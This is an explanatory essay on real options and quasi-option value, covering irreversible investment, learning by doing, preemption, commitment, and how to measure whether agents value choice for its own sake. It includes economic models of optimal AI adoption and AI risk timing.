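Pindyck considers volatility of 20 or 30% conservative for many projects, so these assumptions are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also find that reasonable figures can justify waiting until benefits are twice the costs.

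The threshold rises with volatility, so unpredictable government policy can discourage investment. At 20% volatility, a firm will build a $100 million plant once it is worth $200 million. If unpredictable policy doubles the volatility, a plant worth $200 million justifies spending only about $54 million, so the government would have to pay 46% of the cost to get it built. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives.

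The effect of a higher interest rate depends on whether δ also changes. If r rises from 4% to 8% and δ stays at 4%, the threshold in the first case rises from 2 to about 2.8 times cost because putting off the payment saves more, as Pindyck describes. McDonald and Siegel get the opposite result because they hold the project's growth fixed, so δ rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls to about 1.6 times cost.

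A single threshold isn't always enough. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, consider an investor who can build either a small gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear one. Near the electricity price at which the two are equally profitable, the investor should wait to see which will be better. The investor should build the nuclear plant if the price rises far enough and the gas plant if it falls far enough. The investor may therefore start building after prices have dropped, which never happens in the basic model. At some prices, the investor should wait even though either plant would be worth building immediately if it were the only one available.

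### Is this quasi-option value under another name?

In the notation of Traeger's two-period model, real option value (the Dixit-Pindyck measure) is

max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

For the dam, that is 117 − 100, or 17 million, while the QOV is 27 million. It is worth seeing where Fisher's proof that the two are equal goes wrong. He wrote the real option value as

max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}

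and then cancelled V(1), because it appears on both sides. This leaves Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), which is the QOV. But a term inside a maximum can't be cancelled in this way. Without news, the planner's best choice is to build at once, so V(1) is the very number that the second maximum picks out. Fisher had also let the planner without news postpone the decision, which someone who must act now or never cannot do. The expression he had before cancelling is in fact the value of information from the last section.

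According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate found the mistake, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005. Mensink and Requate showed that real option value is QOV plus what a delay would gain or lose if no news were coming. For the dam, QOV is 27 million and a delay without news loses 10 million, so real option value is 17 million.

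Their formula assumes that waiting is the best plan with news and that building now is at least as good as never building. Traeger gives a version that holds in every case:

real option value = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vˡ(0) − V(1), 0}.

The third term subtracts what the firm could have earned by investing now, if that is positive. The last term keeps the total from going below zero, which would happen only when investing now is better than waiting, because a firm doesn't have to use an option that isn't worthwhile. In Traeger's second example, with γ at 0.6, the first three terms come to 0.3 + 0.6 − 1, or −0.1. The last term adds 0.1, so the real option value is zero even though the QOV is 0.3.

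The two measures are equal if a delay without news would cost nothing, as in Traeger's first example, where the NPV and the SOV are both zero. Real option value can also be larger than the QOV. Suppose there is no uncertainty and the project's value grows by 2% a year, with r at 4% and δ at 2%. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost because its value is growing. The QOV is zero because there is nothing to learn, but the freedom to wait is still valuable. In the first row of the threshold table, by contrast, r and δ are equal and the project has no expected growth, so the threshold is above cost only because of volatility.

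The 2015 paper compares both measures to financial options. Real option value corresponds to an option's time value, which is its price minus whatever the holder would make by exercising it today. QOV corresponds to a much rarer contract, which is worth the smaller of a call and a put (an option to sell). The paper concludes that QOV has only limited use in applied work. Traeger agrees that real option value is the simpler guide to whether to wait, but thinks that QOV and SOV together better explain why, because they separate the gain from learning from the cost of delay. When real option value is zero, the firm also needs to check the NPV, and should invest if it is positive and drop the project if it is negative.

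### Do firms wait when uncertainty rises?

American trade policy in 2025 was close to a natural test because tariffs changed repeatedly and firms could expect to learn more by waiting. The International Chamber of Commerce's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* reports that economic policy uncertainty reached almost 3.5 times its historical average that year, the highest level on record. Most of the increase came abruptly in the first half of the year.

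Many firms responded as the theory predicts. Bloomberg Law's *US Business Put Spending Plans on Ice With Tariffs, Tax-Cut Wait* (2025) reported that business optimism surged after the November 2024 presidential election, but that by the end of March 2025 many executives had put investment plans on hold while they waited to see what would happen to tariffs and a tax bill in Congress. A pending tax bill is a particularly good reason to wait because a vote will settle much of the uncertainty.

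Executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta expected uncertainty to reduce their investment by an average of 13 to 18%, depending on the size of the firm, and by 12 to 24%, depending on the industry (*Uncertainty over trade policy will cut hiring and investment say business execs*, May 2025). These are forecasts, but executives gave similar answers in October 2020, and over the next two years spending on equipment and software was weak at best, while spending on buildings and other structures kept falling. The fall in spending on structures fits the theory, because they are especially hard to put to another use, but the pandemic also gave firms other reasons not to build offices.

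The pattern in Europe is similar. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) studied the same shock for the European Central Bank in *How is trade policy uncertainty affecting euro area activity?* Their estimates suggest that trade policy uncertainty reduced business investment in 2025 by about three times as much as it reduced household consumption, and affected manufacturing more than business services. Other factors offset the damage, and the economy as a whole held up. Scrofani (2026) reviewed several kinds of uncertainty in an August article for the bank and also found that business investment typically suffers more.

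None of this proves that firms were protecting an option. Tariffs make many projects less profitable on average, and a firm might cancel a factory for that reason alone. Uncertainty can also rise in response to some other shock (ECB, 2026), which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in investment the uncertainty caused. These figures also don't show whether firms waited for the right length of time. To check that, an economist would need to know what each project was worth to the firm, how volatile that value was, and how much income the firm lost by waiting.

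Later investment gives better evidence of why firms held back. If they were cancelling bad projects, the lost investment shouldn't come back, but if they were waiting for news, some of it should. Some seems to have come back in the American market for warehouses and factories. The property news service Bisnow reported that deals delayed for months after the tariff announcement of April 2025 closed towards the end of the year. Occupied space grew by just over 60 million square feet in the fourth quarter, the most in two years. A lease is easier to get out of than a factory, but it still commits a firm to a site. Tenants stopped waiting partly because many of their leases were about to expire, which made further delay more expensive.

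## When is it rational to give options up?

The case for waiting has so far assumed that the survey results will arrive whatever the planner does, that the planner can still dam the valley next year, and that the planner who reads the survey will want the same things as the one who waited for it. If any of these assumptions is false, an agent who cares only about results may do better to act early, or even to pay to give up an option.

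### When only acting reveals the facts

Suppose nobody can survey the valley, and the only way to learn its value is to flood part of it and watch what happens to the rest, so a planner who waits learns nothing. Waiting is worth 90 million dollars and building at once is worth 100 million, so building at once looks better.

But the planner may be able to start small. Suppose values are proportional to area, and flooding a tenth of the valley would reveal what the rest is worth. The flooded tenth yields 10 million. A planner with a survey could expect 117 million from the whole valley, so the other nine tenths are worth 90% of that, or 105.3 million. The trial is therefore worth 115.3 million, more than either waiting or building the whole dam.

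Freeman raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher in 1984, and J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently. Arrow and Fisher had assumed independent learning, where information arrives whatever the planner does, rather than dependent learning, where it comes only from acting. Freeman also assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything, so the best trial is the smallest possible one. In the valley, each further tenth the planner floods costs 1.7 million.

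Fisher and Hanemann accepted that developing can be rational when it yields information, but doubted that this is often the case. An oil company that doesn't know whether there is oil off the Californian coast has to drill to find out. But in most decisions where economists had applied quasi-option value, the uncertainty was about what nature is worth, and biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it. Fisher and Hanemann added that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to learn something.

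Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, analyse decisions in which larger trials are more likely to give an answer and information may also arrive without a trial. In the valley example, suppose the survey has only a 25% chance of reporting in time. Waiting is then worth 96.75 million, so the planner should flood the whole valley. Now suppose that flooding also produces information, so that the chance of learning the valley's worth rises steadily from 25% with no flooding to 100% with complete flooding. The best plan is then to flood 58% of the valley, which gives an expected value of 103.6 million. The planner floods less because partial flooding can be informative, and 42% of the valley is left intact, at least for now.

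Attanasi and Montesano call the additional 3.6 million the testing value. This value can also weigh against preservation. If the survey had a 50% chance of reporting in time, a planner who could learn only from the survey would flood none of the valley, while one who could also learn from flooding would flood 37% of it.

### Do AI's harms show up with time or with use?

Economists who study AI adoption disagree about which kind of learning applies, and their views on this largely determine how fast they think society should adopt AI.

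*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%.

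The best plan is to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster progress also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

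In this model, society learns just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much that assumption matters. He considers a regulator who can learn of harm only through people's use of AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. Full adoption brings $10 billion in benefits per period, and if AI is harmful it also does $40 billion of damage. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and adoption is irreversible.

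| Chance that AI is harmful | No news expected | News comes only from use | A lab test would catch half of harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 69% | None |
| 26% | None | 47% | None |

If no news about harm will arrive, the regulator should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25%. If news comes only from use, an optimistic regulator should hold back a little, in case the news is bad, and a pessimistic one should go ahead with a trial. If the news will come from a laboratory, both should wait for it. But if people could learn whether AI was harmful only by using it, and could stop as soon as they found that it was, both regulators should adopt it everywhere at once.

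Gans suggests that laboratory testing works well for products like drugs, whose effects don't change much outside the laboratory. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools or a new social media algorithm. Different harms call for different policies, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Acemoglu and Lensman also concede that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify trying AI in a few sectors first.

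Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study technologies whose risks people discover both by using them and by waiting. They prove that when a regulator does not know how this learning works, an adaptive limit on how quickly the technology can expand gives the best worst-case guarantee.

For a single company, a pilot can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about the technology, because it builds skill. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to install, and next year's AI will be worth either $150,000 or $50,000 to the company, with equal probability. Waiting is worth $22,500. A pilot that made the company 20% better at using AI would raise those payoffs to $180,000 and $60,000, and the option to install would then be worth $36,000. The company should prefer the pilot to waiting if the pilot costs less than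 $13,500.

### When waiting also does lasting damage

A planner who leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but a society that delays cutting its greenhouse gas emissions can't return to its starting point, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Cutting emissions is also hard to undo, since the money goes into power plants and other equipment with few other uses.

Suppose clean power plants would cost $100 billion to build. They will be well worth having if the climate is very sensitive to emissions, which has a 50% chance of being true, and useless otherwise. Society will learn which is true next period. If it waits until then, it will build the plants only if it needs them, at an expected discounted cost of $45 billion. But if the climate is sensitive, emissions in the meantime will do permanent damage. Waiting is better only if the present value of that damage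 is less than $110 billion.

Making either step easier to undo changes the answer. If society could sell unneeded plants for $80 billion, building now would cost only $64 billion on average, and it should wait only if the damage would be less than $38 billion. If instead it couldn't sell the plants but could remove the additional carbon next period for $50 billion, waiting would never cost more than $67.5 billion on average, so it should wait no matter how large the damage is.

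Several economists have studied which irreversibility matters more. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph argued in 1997 that the persistence of greenhouse gases isn't enough to justify earlier cuts. A society that gets bad news can emit less later, so its past emissions constrain it only if it would then want to emit less than zero. Charles Kolstad found in 1996 that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

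Pindyck concluded in a 2002 paper that greater uncertainty is a reason to delay a climate policy. Adopting the policy commits society to the cost of lower emissions far into the future, whereas a short delay adds only a little greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. But *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, cites later work by Pindyck and by Cai and Lontzek as evidence that the irreversibility of emissions usually matters more than this commitment in realistic climate models, which favors a carbon tax soon. These conclusions are easier to reconcile if the tax is a small commitment. A legislature can repeal a tax, so it gives up much less than a permanent programme would. The textbook also notes that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly.

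Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument about developing AI far more capable than people, which he compares to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. During a long delay, people alive today will die of age and disease, permanently losing the chance that better medicine might have saved them. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because a catastrophe could prevent those generations from ever living, while a delay would harm them far less.

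### How much to commit, rather than whether

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner develops everything or nothing. If a planner can instead choose any amount in between, the prospect of better information can be a reason to commit more.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a condition that distinguishes the cases, based on how much developing one more hectare today would reduce the planner's later payoff. In the dam example, if no survey is coming, flooding a hectare now does not reduce the later payoff, because the planner would flood it later anyway. If a survey is coming, the planner may later wish the hectare were still there, so flooding it now carries an expected loss and the planner should develop less.

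Let J(x, π) be the best expected later payoff if the planner develops x now and then holds beliefs π. The slope of J in x is the effect on that payoff of developing slightly more now. If this slope is concave in π, its average over the beliefs the planner might later hold is no higher than its value at today's beliefs. Better information then makes early development less attractive, so the planner should develop less now. If the slope is convex in π, better information means the planner should develop more now. If it is neither, there is no general answer.

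Mäler (2002) shows that the slope is concave if development is irreversible, today's benefits add to tomorrow's, and each further hectare adds less than the one before. But if the planner can pay to restore the land, the slope is neither concave nor convex, and the prospect of information can favor either more or less development now.

Suppose restoring a developed hectare costs $20,000, and development will turn out to be either $100,000 worse than preservation or $40,000 better, with even odds. If no news about which is coming, the planner expects development to be worse on average and would restore the hectare, so developing it now costs $20,000 later. If news will arrive before the restoration decision, the planner would restore the hectare only if development turns out to be worse, so the expected cost is $10,000. If development would bring in $15,000 in the meantime, the planner should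 develop the hectare now only if news is coming (ignoring discounting).

Preferences can also reverse the result. Suppose a village has 100 tonnes of firewood for two winters and would normally burn 50 in each. Before the second winter, a test will show which of many new stove designs gets four times as much heat from each log. The other designs don't work, so without the test the village would keep its old stoves.

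The coming test gives the village a reason to save more wood, because the wood will be worth more next winter, and a reason to burn more now, because the village will need less of it to keep warm. The villagers should burn about 67 tonnes in the first winter if they care a great deal about being warm in both, but only 20 tonnes if they don't much mind a cold winter followed by a very warm one.

These figures assume a standard utility function with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 in the first case and ½ in the second. The coefficient also measures how much the villagers dislike uneven consumption. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that, in a simple model of pollution with this type of utility function, expected scientific progress is likewise a reason to pollute less now if the coefficient is below 1, and more if it is above 1. *The Irreversibility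 Effect Revisited* also finds that the case for committing less fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption over time, but holds in more cases than economists had recognised.

### When someone else may act first

Pindyck's widget maker could earn $386 by waiting a year, or $300 by building at once. The $386 assumes the opportunity will still be there. If the chance that a rival takes it first is more than about 22%, whatever happens to the price, the firm should build now.

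In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) worked out how far competition lowers the investment threshold. In their model, several investors watch the same project, whose value changes at random and which may disappear at any moment. The first to invest gets the project's value minus their own cost, and the others get nothing. Investors know their own costs but not their rivals'.

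An investor who raises the threshold would make more profit, but later and with a smaller chance of being first. The best threshold maximises the product of the profit, today's value of a dollar received when the threshold is reached, and the probability that no rival has a lower cost. The problem is much like bidding in a sealed auction, where a less generous bid would bring a larger profit but is more likely to lose.

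Suppose each investor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 80. Under the two settings that Anderson and colleagues used, an investor with no rivals should wait until the project is worth 1.5 or 1.8 times its cost. With two rivals, the threshold is never more than

(2 × own cost + 80)/3.

An investor whose cost is 50 should therefore wait for a value of 75 or 90 when alone, but no more than 60 with two rivals. An investor whose cost is 80 should follow the ordinary NPV rule and invest as soon as the project is worth 80, because competition has made the option to wait worthless.

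In the experiment, 72 students watched the project's value move across a screen and pressed the space bar to invest. They played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then 10 more alone. In the first 10 rounds, the median value at which they invested was about 80 or 87, depending on the setting. With rivals, it was 66 or 67 in both settings, as the theory predicts. The student with the lowest cost got the project about 80% of the time.

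The students didn't follow the theory in every respect. Investors with higher costs should accept smaller profits, but the students seemed to aim for roughly the same profit whatever their costs. This was hardly a mistake, because the best version of that rule would have cost them less than a cent per round. The winner took everything in this experiment, but rivals are a weaker reason to hurry in markets where the second firm also makes money.

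A rival can limit how long it is sensible to wait without making it sensible to act immediately. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an AI developer that can delay by at most 12 months without letting a rival catch up. At full speed, the developer would need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything. It can therefore spend at most 30 months on that transition before the rival catches up. Gan's figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed.

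To keep the risk below a ceiling of about 1% a month, safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the developer cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, the developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe to 8% by concentrating on safety first and then following its original development path. The delay is valuable in this model because of the research done during it, so a developer that simply stopped for a year would gain no protection.

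### Paying to lose an option

The proof that extra options can't hurt depends on the agent picking the best one and losing nothing by having the choice, and people who expect to be tempted can't assume either.

Suppose a saver can collect $100 in one month or $120 in two. She values any money she can't have immediately at 70% of its face value. Today, the two payments are worth $70 and $84 to her, so she wants to wait for the larger one. In a month, the $100 will be available immediately and worth the full $100, while the $120 will still be worth only $84, so she will take the $100. If she foresees this, she should pay up to $14 today to give up the option of collecting early.

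Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in the mid-1950s. He pointed out that people who recognise it can either bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

Binding yourself also means you can't respond to news. Suppose the saver might have an emergency next month that would make the early $100 as useful to her as $200. The early payment would then be worth $140 from today's point of view, and locking the money away would lose her $56. Even if locking it away is free, she should do so only if the chance of an emergency is below 20%.

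An alternative can be harmful even if the agent never chooses it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a theory of this in 2001. It starts from people's preferences over menus, the sets of alternatives from which they will later choose. Each alternative x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x). A menu A is worth

max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y can each be anything on the menu.

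Say a salad has an ordinary value of 10 and a temptation value of 0, and a burger has an ordinary value of 4 and a temptation value of 5. A menu with only the salad is worth 10, and one with only the burger is worth 4. If both are available, the diner orders the salad, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5. But having to resist the burger takes 5 off the menu's value, so it is worth only 5. The diner would give up as much as 5 to eat at a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, even though they wouldn't order one.

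Giving up an option can also be rational because it changes what other people expect, a reason Thomas Schelling explored in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose an entrepreneur needs $100 for a project that will return $130, and a lender wants $110 back. If nobody could make the entrepreneur repay, she would do best to keep the whole $130. The lender foresees this and refuses to lend, so the entrepreneur earns nothing. If she signs a contract that lets the lender sue her, she loses the option of keeping all the money, but she gets the loan and earns $20. Schelling observed that this makes the right to be sued valuable.

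The same logic applies to threats. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy has more reason to believe that it will fight. This works only if the army has no other way back and the enemy knows that the bridge is gone. If the enemy doesn't know, the army has given up the option to retreat without influencing anyone.

### When to keep an option

Agents who value options only for what they may yield have the strongest reason to keep one open when the following conditions hold. If any one of them fails badly enough, that can outweigh the rest.

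- The step would be expensive to undo.
- News is coming that could change the decision, or the step will become more profitable with time.
- The news will arrive without the agent having to act, and a small trial wouldn't be a better way to get it.
- The income lost and the damage done by waiting are smaller than the gain from being able to decide later.
- If the agent can choose how much to commit, the prospect of news makes committing a little more today look worse, as Epstein's condition requires.
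- Nobody else is likely to take the opportunity first.
- Whoever makes the later choice will share the agent's present goals and won't have to struggle against temptation.
- The agent wouldn't gain more by convincing other people that the option is gone.

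## How can calculated option-keeping be told apart from valuing choice itself?

Economists usually value a menu by its best item. If a diner knows she likes the soup best, adding or removing a salad doesn't change the menu's value to her. Spiller and Ariely (2020), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...?*, apply the same rule to gift cards. If the best use of a $10 card is a $10 book that its owner wouldn't otherwise have bought, the card is worth as much as the book, however many other things the shop sells.

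An agent that knows its tastes and the facts, and cares only about what it ends up with, has no reason to pay for extra options it won't choose. If it does pay for a longer menu, either it doesn't yet know what it will want or it cares about something besides what it ends up with, and the payment alone doesn't show which.

### Not knowing what you will want

The planner in the earlier sections was unsure about the valley, but people can be just as unsure about their own future tastes. Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962) was an early treatment of flexibility under this kind of uncertainty, and Kreps later turned the idea into a theorem.

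*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives the example of Kamala, who loves Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and on others she wants fights. The two moods are equally likely, and she has to pick a cinema before she knows which one she will be in.

| Film | Value if she wants dancing | Value if she wants fights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
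| Mixed film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |

A cinema that shows only one of these films is worth 0 to her. A cinema that shows both the dance film and the fight film is worth 4, the average of 5 and 3, because she can wait until she knows her mood and then pick. Adding the mixed film would add no value, since she would never choose it. But if she had to buy her ticket before she knew her mood, even the cinema with all three films would be worth 0.

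In general, a menu A is worth

V(A) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where s is one of the tastes the person might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. This is the calculation of the planner who expects a survey, with tastes in place of facts about the valley.

Kreps (1979) showed in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* that, if there are finitely many items, any consistent ranking of menus fits a formula of this kind as long as it meets two conditions. First, a menu must never be worse than a shorter version of itself, which excludes the diner who would pay to keep burgers off the menu. Second, if adding tea to a menu of coffee is no gain, adding tea to a menu of coffee and juice must be no gain either.

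### Wanting the choice itself

Under the best-item rule, a shopper who loses every alternative except the one she would have bought is no worse off. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) doubts this because choosing may itself be part of a good life. A person who fasts and a person who starves for lack of food both go without eating, but only the person fasting could have eaten. If someone takes her food away, she loses something, even though she wasn't going to eat it.

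Sen suggests describing what a person gets as "item x, chosen from menu S". Fasting and starving are then different outcomes, and a person who pays to keep food in the house is buying the outcome she prefers. This may be a good description, but it makes the two motives impossible to separate, because any payment for choice now counts as a payment for a better outcome. Sen points out that a standard test of consistent choice then rules out nothing. An observer who wants to measure what people pay for choice has to describe the outcomes without mentioning the alternatives.

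If choice does matter in itself, how much choice does a given menu offer? Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that only one ranking satisfies three plausible assumptions:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two items offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or taking the same item off both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

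The only ranking left is by number of items, regardless of their quality. For example, a menu of apples and pears offers the same freedom as one of cake and stale bread. Apples alone offer as much freedom as cake alone, so apples and pears offer as much as cake and pears. Pears alone offer as much as stale bread alone, so cake and pears offer as much as cake and stale bread. Similar steps work for any two menus of equal length.

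Pattanaik and Xu call this counting principle naive. Foster traces the naivety to the assumption about single items. He finds that even with weaker versions of the other two assumptions, the ranking still depends on the number of items, although there may be a limit beyond which more items add nothing.

Counting the options on a menu measures only how much freedom it offers. Somebody could agree that three bad hospitals offer more freedom than two good ones and still prefer the good ones. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask which menu is better overall. By their definition, a person reveals that they value freedom intrinsically if they judge that menu A offers more freedom than menu B, think the best item on B is at least as good as the best on A, and still consider A better overall.

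### Why a liking for long menus proves little

It is hard to infer a motive from a ranking of menus because Kreps's conditions are so easy to meet. Suppose Ana loves choice for its own sake and always prefers a longer menu. She meets the condition that no menu is worse than a shorter version of itself. She also meets the condition about tea, because it applies only when an extra item is no gain, and that never happens for Ana. Some set of possible future tastes would therefore lead a pure calculator to rank every menu exactly as Ana does.

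Foster describes an extreme case. Suppose a calculating chooser has no idea which of three films she will like, so every order of preference is equally likely. A film is worth 3 if it turns out to be her favorite, 2 if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. A menu of one film is then worth 2 on average, a menu of two is worth 2⅔, and a menu of all three is worth 3. She ranks menus by the number of films, just as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, even though she doesn't care about freedom. Foster takes this as a sign of how unrealistic the counting rule is. It also means that an observer can't conclude that someone cares about freedom just because they rank menus this way.

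Even if the uncertainty is real, a ranking of menus doesn't show how large it is. Kamala would rank every set of films the same way if she wanted dancing a quarter of the time instead of half, as long as all the values for those nights were twice as large and the values for other nights were a third smaller. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) inferred more by giving people a richer set of options, which leaves only one possible set of future tastes.

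Ahn and Sarver (2013) combined people's rankings of menus with their later choices from those menus. If people correctly anticipate their later choices, these data reveal both the probability of each taste and how much each one matters. In practice, a woman who keeps tea in the cupboard because she might want it should sometimes drink it. If she has coffee a hundred evenings in a row, uncertainty about her tastes seems a poor explanation for keeping the tea, unless she misjudged herself or is saving it for a rare evening when it will matter a lot.

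Data from ordinary life rarely allow such checks. Economists have suggested that love of autonomy is one reason many self-employed people earn less than they could in a job. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, object that any pay gap that remains after accounting for other causes may only reflect a cause that researchers measured badly or left out. They think surveys have a similar problem, because people who say they value control may be thinking of the results it brings. To isolate the motive, an experimenter has to fix people's tastes and information before putting a price on the choice.

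### Measuring the excess

Suppose item a is worth 5, and item b is worth either 0 or 8 with even odds. The agent will learn which before it chooses. With only a on the menu, it gets 5. With both, it takes a if b turns out to be worth 0 and b if it turns out to be worth 8, for an average of 6.5. Having b on the menu therefore adds 1.5, so an agent that pays 2 to keep it makes an excess payment of 0.5. For any menu A and any price P,

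excess payment = P − [V(A with b) − V(A)].

If the agent knows that b is worth exactly 4, its average value, it will always take a, which is worth 5. Keeping b then adds nothing, and the whole payment of 2 is excess. The same is true if b is worth 0 or 8 but the agent learns which only after choosing, because it must then compare 5 with an average of 4.

As with the council's refusals, a single payment gives only a lower limit on the most the agent would pay, so the experimenter has to raise the price until the agent gives b up. If the agent keeps b at a price of 2 and gives it up at 3, the most it would pay is between 2 and 3, which is 0.5 to 1.5 more than b adds.

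All of this requires the experimenter to know what a and b are worth to the agent. Freundt and colleagues avoid this problem by making the instrumental value of choosing zero. Each participant first chooses ten times between two lotteries. One lottery stays the same, while the top prize of the other changes from round to round, so that the experimenters can estimate the prize at which the participant would like both equally. They then measure how much she would pay to choose between the two equally liked lotteries herself rather than have someone else choose. Since she is equally happy with either lottery, any payment exceeds the instrumental value of choosing.

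In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023), participants decide between a "free" option, where they pick one of two images, and a "forced" option, where the computer always picks the same third image. They have already learned how often each image pays. In one version, the computer's image and one of the two free images always pay, and the other free image never does. Participants therefore can't earn more by choosing freely, and they earn less if they pick the wrong image.

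### What a calculator and an agent with a drive would do

Suppose two agents face options a and b. One is a pure calculator. The other makes the same calculations but also has an autonomy drive, so having b to choose from is worth an extra 1 to it. The table shows the most each would pay to keep b as the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Calculator | Agent with a drive |
|---|---|---|
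| Original example: b is worth 0 or 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Less uncertainty: b is worth 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Less time: one day left, with a 50% chance of news | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Poorer information: a report on b that is right 80% of the time | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| More reversible: the agent can buy b back for 1 after the news | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Dominated option: b is certainly worth 4, less than a | 0 | 1 |
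| A person, not an accident, would take b away | 1.5 | 2.5, or more with reactance |

Both agents pay less when b is less useful, and both give it up if the price is too high, so responding sensibly to prices and news doesn't rule out a drive. The evidence for a drive is whatever an agent pays beyond what the calculator would pay. This excess is easiest to see where the calculator would pay nothing, because in other cases a small mistake about what b is worth could look like a drive.

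If b's value is uncertain but can only be 3 or 5, b can't beat a, so an agent that only calculates pays nothing to keep b available. An agent with a drive to keep options open still pays 1.

**Remaining time.** Suppose that each day, if the news about b hasn't already come, it has an even chance of arriving. The calculator will pay up to 1.125 to keep the option open with two days left, 0.75 with one, and nothing at the deadline. A falling price is limited evidence of calculation, because an agent that likes having a choice may also pay less when it will have that choice for only a day. The experimenter can separate the two by keeping the deadline fixed and changing the date of the news.

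**Expected information.** A report on b that is right only 60% of the time can't change a calculator's choice, like an unreliable survey of the valley, so the calculator has no use for the report or for b. A drive to keep options open doesn't depend on the report. *Distinguishing between intrinsic and instrumental sources of the value of choice* (2024) tests a related idea in two experiments that varied how much people's choices affected the outcome. The weaker the connection, the less a calculator should care about choosing.

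**Reversibility.** If getting b back were free, a calculator would pay nothing to keep it. An agent with a drive to have the choice available at every moment would still pay 1. But an agent that only wants to be able to choose when the time comes would have no reason to pay, so a refusal to pay doesn't show that an agent lacks a drive.

One test is to offer an agent an extra item that it knows is worse than another on the menu. An agent that keeps options only for their calculated value will pay nothing for the item. An agent that follows the counting rule, which values a menu by its number of items, will pay as much for it as for any other. The extra item should be only slightly worse, because an agent that values choice might still want only alternatives it could reasonably choose.

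This test can miss the drive to have a choice for its own sake if another mistake offsets it. Spiller and Ariely propose that people judge a voucher by something like the average value of its uses. If a voucher has two uses, worth $10 and $6 to someone, that person might value it at $8. If they also valued having a choice at $2, they would pay $10, the same as someone who valued the voucher only by its best use.

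One test is whether it matters who imposes the loss. The calculator, like the calculating council, will pay no more to stop an official from removing b than to stop a storm from destroying it. Reactance would look like Sen's example of a reader who prefers *The Times* but might pick another newspaper if the government insisted on *The Times*.

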